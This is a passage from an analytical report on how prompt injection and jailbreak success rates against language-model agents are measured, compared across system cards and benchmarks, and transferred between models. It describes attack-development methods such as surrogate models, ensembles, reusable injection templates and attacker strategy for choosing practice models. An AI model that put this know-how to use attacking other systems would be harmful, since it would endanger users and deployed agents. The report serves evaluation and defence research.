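Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the remaining scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.82 per cent), followed by computer use (3.13 per cent) and coding (2.51 per cent). Opus 4.5, however, had a higher rate for computer use (1.1 per cent) than for tool use (0.6 per cent). Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for computer use was also higher, at 16.2 per cent, almost twice its rate for tool use.

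More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against one as against the other. Across all the models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond score and attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. The choice of model mattered much more than the style of attack. Forged reasoning, which worked well for Ye and colleagues and for GPT-Red, had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in the Arena, but its 4.3 per cent was not far above the overall rate of 3.2 per cent. Most of the models had their reasoning turned off, which may have made this technique less effective.

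Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models did best. But participants saw only random names for the models, which made it hard to go easier on one company's. Most models also faced a similar number of attackers, about 130 to 160.

The rates look more precise than they are. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.68 to 4.96 per cent for tool use, which is narrow because it was calculated as if every attempt were independent. But a small number of skilled participants contributed a large share of the results, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed counted again. The organisers also ran each attack only once. When they later reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

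Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because real attackers would know less than the participants did. This accounts for the participants' knowledge but not their skill, since the rates average over all participants, including people who had never attacked a model before. An expert with the same information could do much better than the average.

### Why DTap's rates are so much higher

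Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it was probably the model behind the Claude Code agent that failed about 25 per cent of the time in DTap. In the Arena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 1.0 per cent of the time.

| | AgentDojo | The Arena | DTap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the attacks | Whatever method the researcher is testing | 464 contest participants | An automated attacker, with human review |
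| One attempt | One user task paired with one attacker's goal | Any attack a participant tried | One finished attack for one goal |
| Success | The attacker reaches the goal | A harmful action, usually with a reply that hides it | A harmful result in the simulated service |
| Judge | A program | A program for the action, a language model for the reply | A program |
| User's task | Measured under attack too | Not a general requirement | Measured on separate tasks |

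The most important difference is probably what counts as an attempt. A participant in the Arena might need 50 drafts to find one that works, and the 49 failures all lower the rate. DTap tested its drafts on a surrogate agent and did not count the failures. The Arena's data support this explanation. When its organisers tested the models only on attacks that had already worked against at least one of them, the rates rose to between 2.5 and 53 per cent.

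Other differences also tend to raise DTap's success rate relative to the Arena's. DTap allows injections in tools and skills, which worked better than those in outside content, while the Arena allowed one injection in one piece of outside content. Unlike the Arena, DTap does not require the agent to hide what it did. Arena participants could see the conversation, but this advantage evidently did not outweigh the other differences.

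The Arena's rate estimates how often an attempt by a mixed crowd succeeds, and DTap's rate estimates how often a prepared attack succeeds. DTap's rate is more relevant to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a payment account, because a thief will test an attack before using it.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so testers often report ASR at k, the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives:

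ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which builds on the Arena with 28 new scenarios, can be used to check this formula. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the benchmark that had worked on many models. The table below also includes Claude Opus 4.5's results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The predictions come from the formula.

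| Model | ASR at 1 | k | Predicted ASR at k | Measured ASR at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured figure is lower than the calculated one in every case. Rounding explains only some of the gap for Opus 5, because even a rate of 0.15 per cent, the lowest that rounds to 0.2, would give 2.2 per cent at 15 attempts if the attempts were independent.

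The formula overestimates because it assumes that all scenarios are equally hard. When each scenario i has its own probability pᵢ, the correct calculation is to apply the formula to each one and then average:

ASR at k = the average over scenarios of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

The successes measured for Sol must be concentrated in some of the scenarios. Sol's average success rate was 3.1 per cent per attempt and 20.0 per cent over 15 attempts. If all scenarios were equally hard, 15 attempts at the 3.1 per cent rate would break 38 per cent of them. If instead eight out of ten were impossible to break and attempts on the other two succeeded 15.5 per cent of the time, the average per attempt would still be 3.1 per cent. Fifteen attempts would then have a 92 per cent chance of breaking each of those two, for an average of 18 per cent across all ten, which is close to Sol's result. The true spread is surely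 less extreme than in this example.

The formula's error grows with the number of attempts because an attacker soon breaks the weak scenarios and gains little from trying them again. For Opus 4.5, the error was about 5 percentage points at ten attempts and 36 at a hundred.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 14 scenarios where the model controlled a computer. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each, or 2,800 in all. With reasoning on, about 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The published average success rate was 0.54 per cent, but the rate was about 7.5 per cent in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen. In coding, the average was almost the same, at 0.56 per cent, but the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios.

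An average success rate of half a per cent can mean that an attacker rarely succeeds at any task, or that one kind of task is quite easy to attack. A company deploying the model needs to know which is true, and whether its own product resembles the vulnerable task. An attacker who can choose among many companies will look for one whose product does.

Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. The IPI benchmark uses a fixed set of existing attacks, so they aren't revised after a failure. A person or program that revises each attack after seeing the last reply may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. In the Arena, this effect was small for the participants as a group. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, though for several models they rose faster for a while, possibly because participants were reusing an attack that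 had worked.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose a company invites the public to attack its mail assistant, and all 6,000 attempts fail. The success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

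The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 6,000 failures, the bound is 0.05 per cent, or one success in 2,000 attempts. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one success would have been more than 95 per cent. An attacker who could send thousands of emails might still get one through.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a crowd's attempts seldom are, because people share ideas and copy what they have read. If the 6,000 attempts were 60 ideas, each tried 100 times with small changes, they would amount to closer to 60 independent tests, and the bound on the chance that the next new idea succeeds would be about 5 per cent.

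In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23 per cent on the success rate. But attempts on the same scenario have a lot in common, so it is safer to count scenarios. The bound is then 3/129, which means that at least one of ten such attempts might succeed in up to 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios.

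Both bounds apply only to the kind of attacker that was tested, because the formula assumes that future attempts come from the same source as past ones. No number of failures by amateurs can rule out success by an expert. For example, the version of RL-Hammer trained only on a weak model never succeeded against GPT-4o, but a bound calculated from those failures would have been badly wrong for the version trained on both models.

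A company can reduce but not eliminate this problem by inviting stronger attackers and paying them well. It also has to repeat the test after changing the model or giving the agent new tools, because the bound applies only to the system that people attacked.

### Different surfaces and safeguards

Prompt injection success rates for the same model can vary widely between environments. VentureBeat gives an example from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

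These last two figures match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of computer use had 14 scenarios. If the February tests also had 14, each scenario changes the result by seven percentage points, and the benefit of the safeguards comes from three scenarios.

VentureBeat describes the comparison as moving the same attack from one surface to another. In the tests of Opus 5, at least, more than the surface changes. Coding and computer use have separate scenarios, and the attacker prepares differently for them. For coding, it practises against earlier models and then attacks the new one, while for computer use it practises directly on the test cases. The browser test uses attacks written by professionals. These are the results for Opus 5 with thinking on:

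| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The browser looks like the weakest surface without safeguards, and it may look like the strongest with them partly because its safeguards were stronger. In the first two tests, Anthropic added only probes, which check the results of tool calls for possible injections before the model acts on them. In the browser test, it also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out, so an attack had to get past both.

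A model's reasoning setting can affect an attack's success rate as much as the surface being attacked, and the effect can go in either direction. Turning thinking on lowered the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44 to 7.03 per cent in coding but raised it from 17.8 to 31.5 per cent in the browser. A single figure for the model would hide both effects.

Newer models have not always been safer. According to VentureBeat, 5.9 per cent of attack attempts in the browser test succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports a rate of 29.7 per cent for the model's successor, Mythos 5, although no attack succeeded once the strongest safeguards were on.

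Comparisons between system cards are riskier because the tests change. The attack success rate in coding was zero for Opus 4.6 in February, but 7 and 17 per cent for the later Opus 4.8 in the Opus 5 card. The newer model may be easier to attack, but the attacker may just as well have improved, since it had trained on earlier models. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing both models against the same attacker.

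Small differences within a table can also be noise. In the coding test, Mythos 5 failed in 8 scenarios without probes and 11 with them, although the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell slightly. A few rare successes probably happened to occur in different scenarios on the second run, since the probes filter incoming text and are unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

The success rate with safeguards is usually more relevant to people who use a finished product. Anthropic published rates for its Chrome extension with four models. Without safeguards, they ranged from 8.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 13.8 per cent for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. With improved safeguards, they ranged from 1.4 to 2.4 per cent, so the choice of model mattered less than whether the safeguards were on. The higher figures are more relevant to developers who build agents on the bare model, because they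 may not get those safeguards.

### What the developers publish

Anthropic reports the share of attacks that succeed, while OpenAI often reports the share that fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the model's robustness to indirect injections written by GPT-Red at 99.79 per cent, compared with 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain of less than four points is an eighteenfold reduction in the attack success rate, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. For direct injections, Astra's robustness was 99.99 per cent.

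As with GPT-5.6, these are OpenAI's own tests of a model that it had trained against its own automated attacker. The improvement was smaller on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0 per cent for Sol to 8.5 per cent for Astra, roughly a threefold reduction. Rates at 15 attempts slightly understate large differences because they cannot exceed 100 per cent, but that explains only a small part of why the improvement was smaller.

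Astra's 8.5 per cent equals Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the Arena, but Gemini's figure is the share of all attempts, good and bad, that succeeded, while Astra's is the chance that at least one of 15 selected attacks works in a scenario. Astra is therefore almost certainly much more robust than Gemini.

Astra's rate of 8.5 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 2.0 per cent that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, although both come from Gray Swan attacks and 15 attempts. Sol's rate was 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's test and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's, which included attacks from a later contest round in April 2026 that were probably harder to resist. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them. Because both companies tested Sol, its results allow a rough comparison. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's test, and Astra's was just under a third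 of Sol's in OpenAI's. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant, but the two companies would have to run the same attacks to confirm it.

A shared set of attacks may still favour some models over others. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not comparable with the others, because the attacks came from a contest in which participants had attacked that model. Attacks selected using a model will naturally make that model look worse. The best result from another company in Anthropic's comparison was 16.5 per cent, for Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic ran the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

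Two tests gave conflicting results for the smaller versions of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's tests with indirect attacks, success rates were lower for the mid-sized Terra (3.32 per cent) and the smallest model, Luna (2.94 per cent), than for Sol. On the IPI benchmark, Anthropic found the reverse order and much larger differences. Success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0 per cent for Sol, 30.4 per cent for Terra and 43.9 per cent for Luna. All three models may have learned to resist GPT-Red about equally well, with the smaller ones learning less that helps against attacks written by people. A customer choosing a cheap model for an agent would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

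OpenAI now publishes much more than it did in the spring. VentureBeat notes that the April card for GPT-5.5 had only one section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks against connectors, the links between a model and services such as mail. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models had nearly perfect scores, as Anthropic did with ART. Replacing a test that has become too easy is sensible, but it leaves no single measure for comparing older models with the newest.

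Anthropic's latest releases continue the general trend. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports an improvement in the cheaper Haiku 5.5 too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is more cautious. It reports that the model performed "similarly or better" compared with Opus 5 on every injection test included, but that in some respects the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

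## How transfer between systems is measured

An attacker who cannot test on the target can develop the attack on a surrogate model instead, which researchers call a transfer attack. Success rates vary widely. DTap's injections, developed on a surrogate agent, often worked on other agents, while the road signs that Wang and colleagues computed on public detectors failed on almost every production car. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of adversarial images that transfer ranges from a few per cent to almost 100 per cent, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

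### The transfer rate and the transfer matrix

The transfer rate from model A to model B is the share of attacks successful on A that also succeed on B:

transfer rate from A to B = attacks that succeed on both A and B / attacks that succeed on A

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines jailbreak transfer relative to a success criterion chosen in advance, such as a safety classifier or a human judge. Without a shared criterion, a tester could judge the source and target models by different standards.

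A transfer matrix shows transfer rates for many models at once, with source models as rows and target models as columns. Suppose a tester runs the same 100 injections on two mail assistants. Assistant A follows 10 of them, assistant B follows 40, and 8 work on both.

| Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 100% |

The 80 per cent and 20 per cent rates are based on the same eight injections, which work on both systems. The rate from A to B is four times the rate from B to A only because A followed 10 injections and B followed 40. The rate from B to A could not exceed 25 per cent, even if all 10 injections that work on A also worked on B.

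The figure changes with the denominator. Eight injections are 8 per cent of all 100, and 19 per cent of the 42 that worked on at least one assistant. Some papers instead report the share of all the attacker's prepared inputs that succeed against the target, whether or not they worked on the surrogate. For B, that share would be 40 per cent.

Dividing the transfer rate by the target's ordinary failure rate shows how much two models' weaknesses overlap. B follows 40 per cent of all the injections but 80 per cent of those that work on A, so the ratio is two. The ratio is also two in the other direction, since A follows 10 per cent of all the injections and 20 per cent of those that work on B. Both directions always give the same ratio, so it does not favour the more robust model.

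A target may also fail without any attack. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* illustrates transfer with a jailbreak that was written for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and also worked on OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022. OPT-125m has no safety training to overcome, so its harmful answer is weak evidence that the jailbreak had any effect. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in its transfer charts by leaving out requests that the target answers without an attack.

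### Surrogates for classifiers

An attacker without the target's training data can train a surrogate on the target's answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. They started with 150 handwritten digits, asked the service to label them, and trained their own network on the labels. They then made a new image from each old one:

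new image = x + λ · sign(gradient of the surrogate's score for the label the target gave x)

Here λ is a fixed step size. The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly and the target's labels are most informative about the target's decision boundaries. The researchers had the target label the new images, retrained the surrogate, and repeated the process. When they used random noise to choose the new images, the surrogate failed to learn.

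After six rounds the surrogate recognised only 81 per cent of test digits, compared with the target's 95 per cent, but the target still misclassified 84.24 per cent of the images that Papernot and colleagues computed on the surrogate using FGSM with a budget of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues, who had the weights, used the same method and budget to make an ordinary digit classifier misclassify 93.6 per cent of images, so lacking the weights seems to have made the attack only a little less effective. A surrogate built from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad was only 67 per cent accurate, but the target still misclassified 78.72 per cent of the images computed on it.

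The trackpad version needed labels for about 6,400 images. After that, the attacker could compute any number of adversarial digits without another query. The ImageNet query attack described earlier needed a median of 11,550 queries per photograph, but digits are a far easier task than ImageNet photographs.

Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression, a simple linear method, for the surrogates. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19 per cent of the images and Google's misclassified 88.94 per cent. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that Amazon's model also used logistic regression, which may help explain its higher rate.

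These results are less alarming than they seem, partly because the researchers had trained all three targets through their own accounts, on simple tasks. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues point out that the Google service in this experiment was designed for customers to train on their own data, whereas Google trained Google Cloud Vision on its own large collection. The researchers also calculated the rates over all the images they generated, including some that the target would have misclassified anyway.

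#### Several surrogates at once

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer between five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Adversarial images computed on one network usually made another give a wrong label, but almost never the one the attacker had chosen.

The researchers suspected that an image which fools several models is more likely to fool another. They therefore computed each image on four networks together and tested it on the fifth:

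minimise −log(weighted average probability of the chosen label over the four surrogates) + λ · (size of the change)

| Surrogates | Any wrong label on another network | The chosen wrong label on another network |
|---|---|---|
| One | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Four | 94–100% | 11–46% |

The changes were large, averaging 17 to 31 brightness levels out of 255, depending on the test. Changes of less than two levels were enough to fool the surrogate but transferred poorly. The transfer rate therefore depends heavily on the perturbation budget, and an image that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the target's.

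Liu, Chen and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service that they had not queried while computing the images. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 76 per cent of the targeted images computed on four networks and to 57 per cent of those computed on one. It gave labels close to the target label to 18 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second. Clarifai has its own list of labels, so the researchers had to judge which labels were close enough.

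Computing an attack on more surrogate models may not help if the models are all alike. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and found no clear benefit from computing an attack on more of them. By contrast, Liu, Chen and colleagues had used networks of three different designs.

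#### What predicts transfer

A surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier, images from a surrogate with 60 per cent accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from surrogates with 71 per cent. In their test on digits, transfer rates ranged from 43 to 76 per cent depending on the surrogate's architecture, although they describe the architecture as having limited impact. The largest drop came from removing the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image.

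According to Ball and colleagues, Demontis and colleagues argued in 2019 that transfer depends on the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients. The importance of gradients follows from how the attacks work. If an attacker makes a small change of L2 size ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss changes by approximately:

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

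where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the attack is as good as one computed on the target. If they are at right angles, it has almost no effect.

Papernot and colleagues found that their surrogates' gradients correlated with the target's. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles, but this does not necessarily contradict the first result. A 299 × 299 colour photograph has 268,203 dimensions, and in a space that large the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.002, so a cosine that looks like zero can still be well above chance. The ImageNet networks' decision boundaries also lay close together, so a large enough change in one direction could cross several of them. One possible reason, from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues' account of non-robust features, is that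 networks trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile patterns.

### The dispute over language models

Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that GCG suffixes computed on open language models also jailbroke commercial ones. Gupta and colleagues reported that suffixes computed on the open model Vicuna increased harmful output by about 24 per cent across GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. These results suggested that anyone with an open model could prepare attacks on models whose weights were secret.

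In 2024 Meade and colleagues found such suffixes to be far less universal. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, also describe jailbreak transfer as inconsistent, especially to models with heavy safety training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) suggests a cause. When the source model was recognising the prompt's intent, a GCG suffix accounted for 63 per cent of the importance it gave to the parts of the prompt. The suffix accounted for only 35 per cent on the target model, so the harmful request was again prominent enough for the model to refuse it.

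The disagreement is partly about what counts as transfer. A suffix may work on several commercial models without working on most models. Gupta and colleagues computed GCG suffixes on pairs of vision-language models (language models that also accept pictures) and tested them on 14 others, using no pictures with any of the models. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the 14, and was often higher on models built on the same language model as the source. Someone who tested that suffix on only two or three models could have concluded either that it transfers or that it doesn't.

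#### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

Also in 2024, two groups, one led by Schaeffer and the other by Rando, independently tried to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models and largely failed. This was surprising because adversarial images can transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks can transfer between language models.

Gupta and colleagues, who include Schaeffer, explain it by where the attack enters the model. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second network rotates the representation and adjusts w to compensate, so that it gives the same output for every input. Any change to the input then affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds a change directly to the internal representation, it points in a different direction relative to the second network's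 weights. For a random rotation, the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, has an average size of about:

√(2 / πH)

With 4,096 internal dimensions, that is 1.2 per cent, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

In many vision-language models, the encoded image goes straight into the language model's internal space. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat an image as a change to the representation and text as the real input. To test this idea on language models, they optimised a block of 80 embeddings to jailbreak one model and inserted it into others with the same number of internal dimensions. The block almost never jailbroke the other models. Image jailbreaks did transfer between vision-language models whose internal spaces were sufficiently aligned. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because it predicted that exception.

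One step of the argument is open to question because a picture is also an input. If two vision-language models gave the same output for every picture, image attacks would transfer perfectly between them. The failures to transfer therefore also depend on the models processing pictures differently, which the mathematical example doesn't show.

The explanation also does not mean that pictures are safe for commercial agents. Some of the shopping agents that Chen Wu and colleagues hijacked used captions from an open model that the attack had targeted directly, so the attack did not have to transfer to another model.

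#### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

Angell and colleagues ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model. They measured a jailbreak's strength on one model, the source, by the average harmfulness of the ten answers. They counted it as successful on another model, the target, if the most harmful of that model's ten answers passed a threshold. Strength on the source predicted success on the target better when the two models were similar, and no pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer.

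The researchers measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts, checking how often prompts that were close together in one model's internal representations were also close together in the other's. This measure ignores rotation, so it would count Gupta and colleagues' two example networks as identical. Two models can therefore be similar enough to share text jailbreaks, while an attack on one model's internal representations still fails on the other.

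Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. They trained one open model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and included the imitator's own refusals in the training data to preserve its safety training. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. This applies Papernot and colleagues' method to language models. It is a problem for providers because an attacker needs to send only ordinary requests to collect the training data.

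Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and measured how far each suffix shifted the model's activations along the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests. Suffixes that pushed the activations further away from refusal transferred better, and requests that activated refusal only weakly were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests hardly helped to predict whether a suffix for one would work on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were computed for but worked on others.

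The newest comparison is in a 2026 review of jailbreaks that shares the short title *SoK* with the injection taxonomy discussed earlier. The most transferable attack in the comparison succeeded on about 43 per cent of attempts on average, with source models that included Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. All three target models were open and had 27 billion parameters or fewer, so the figure is weak evidence about the commercial models that people worried about after Zou and colleagues' result.

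### Handwritten and persuasive injections

Unlike GCG suffixes, injections in ordinary language do not depend on exact tokens. Korgul and colleagues ran 630 persuasive injections from their TRAP benchmark on six models. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that attacks which break robust models transfer best.

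The asymmetry comes almost entirely from the denominator, which is the number of injections that worked on the source model. Every model faced the same injections, so the published percentages can be converted to counts. GPT-5 followed 80 injections and Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed 128, with 72 in common. The transfer rate is therefore 90.0 per cent from GPT-5 to Claude and 56.2 per cent from Claude to GPT-5. The last column below shows the highest average each source could have reached, given how many injections worked on each target.

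| Source | Successful injections | Average transfer rate | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82.5% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 70.4% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 68.9% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 55.0% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 51.1% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 39.1% | 49% |

Every source reached between about 72 and 83 per cent of its maximum, and DeepSeek-R1 did better than most by this measure. Llama 4 Maverick's result is also a reason not to treat the transfer rate as a sign of robustness. It has the second-highest rate, but it may have followed few injections only because it completed few tasks of any kind.

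Injections that worked on either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5 were about twice as likely as injections overall to work on the other. DeepSeek-R1 followed 43 per cent of all the injections and 89 per cent of those that worked on GPT-5. GPT-5 followed 13 per cent of all the injections and 26 per cent of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

#### The Arena's transfer experiment

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena on all 13 models in the contest and on two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. The attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25 to 64 per cent of the time on more vulnerable models.

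Counting alone cannot explain this matrix, because participants wrote different attacks for different models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that some attacks are stronger than others and some models are more resistant, so an attack that works on the most resistant model usually works on the rest. Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry with GCG suffixes, which transferred better from Llama 3.2 to the less safety-trained Qwen 2.5 than in the other direction. Both explanations predict this asymmetry, and neither experiment can distinguish between them.

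The transfer rates from Opus 4.5 are based on only 44 attacks, so each has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points, or more if some of the attacks are near-copies. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may have inflated transfer.

They then searched the successful attacks for groups with nearly the same wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks that told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, though no single text necessarily worked in all 21 scenarios, or on all nine models in any of them. All 63 came from one participant, which shows that one person with a good template can adapt it to many tasks by changing only a few words.

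#### Attacking without a test

When an attacker cannot test on the target, the best surrogate depends on how many attempts they can make. If an attacker uses all 630 of TRAP's injections on GPT-5, 80 succeed, or 13 per cent. If they try the injections on DeepSeek-R1 first and keep the 273 that work, 71 succeed on GPT-5, or 26 per cent, so even this weak surrogate doubles the success rate and loses only nine working attacks. Testing on Claude Sonnet 3.7 instead leaves 128 injections, of which 56 per cent work on GPT-5.

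An attacker who can send only one email should therefore practise on the most robust model they can reach. This takes more work, since at the Arena's overall rates a participant needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Practising on a commercial model is also riskier than on an open one, which the attacker can run in private. But an attack developed only on a weak model may be useless against a strong one, as RL-Hammer's results against GPT-4o showed.

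### Test sets chosen by their results

Suppose 100 injections work on model A. Of these, 20 also work on model B and 30 on model C, including 10 that work on both. The transfer rate from A to B is 20 per cent. A tester who wants strong attacks might keep only the 40 that work on B or C. The measured rate from A to B would then rise to 50 per cent, because 20 of those 40 work on B, even though neither the model nor the attacks have changed. If the tester published only the attacks that failed on B, the measured rate would be zero.

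Some attack sets from the Arena would give a biased measure of transfer because of how the attacks were selected. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but had not transferred to any closed model, presumably so that the release would do little harm. Using them to measure transfer from Qwen to those closed models would show almost none. The 1,130 attacks that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 5 were selected because they had worked on many models, so they would exaggerate how often a typical injection transfers. Both sets are still useful for comparing models that were not used to select the attacks.

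The 2,679 attacks in the transfer experiment have a milder form of the problem, because each had already worked on at least one of the 13 models and the organisers included that model in the rerun. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5 per cent of them, or about 67 attacks. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 worked again, so at most about 45 of the other 2,635 succeeded, or 1.7 per cent. Roughly a third or more of its published transfer rate therefore comes from attacks that had already worked on it.

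Luck also affects which attacks enter such a set. The contest ran each attack only once, so an attack that works half the time had an even chance of counting as a success. If a set of attacks works in 60 per cent of reruns on its source model and 45 per cent of runs on another model, the attacks are three quarters as effective on the second model as on the source, though 45 per cent looks poor if the source rate is assumed to be 100 per cent. A matrix is therefore easier to interpret if its diagonal shows the results of rerunning each attack on its source, as the Arena's does.

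The cleanest way to avoid selection is to fix the set of attacks before trying any of them on the target. Liu, Chen and colleagues did this by leaving one network out of each group of surrogates, and Gupta and colleagues did it by testing suffixes on 14 models that were not used to compute them. The closest case in the Arena is Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. It failed on 16 per cent of the 2,679 attacks, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Selection explains part of that gap, since 344 of the attacks were included because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed on about 37 per cent of the rest, so most of the gap reflects a real difference between the two models.

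## What defences do to the measured rates

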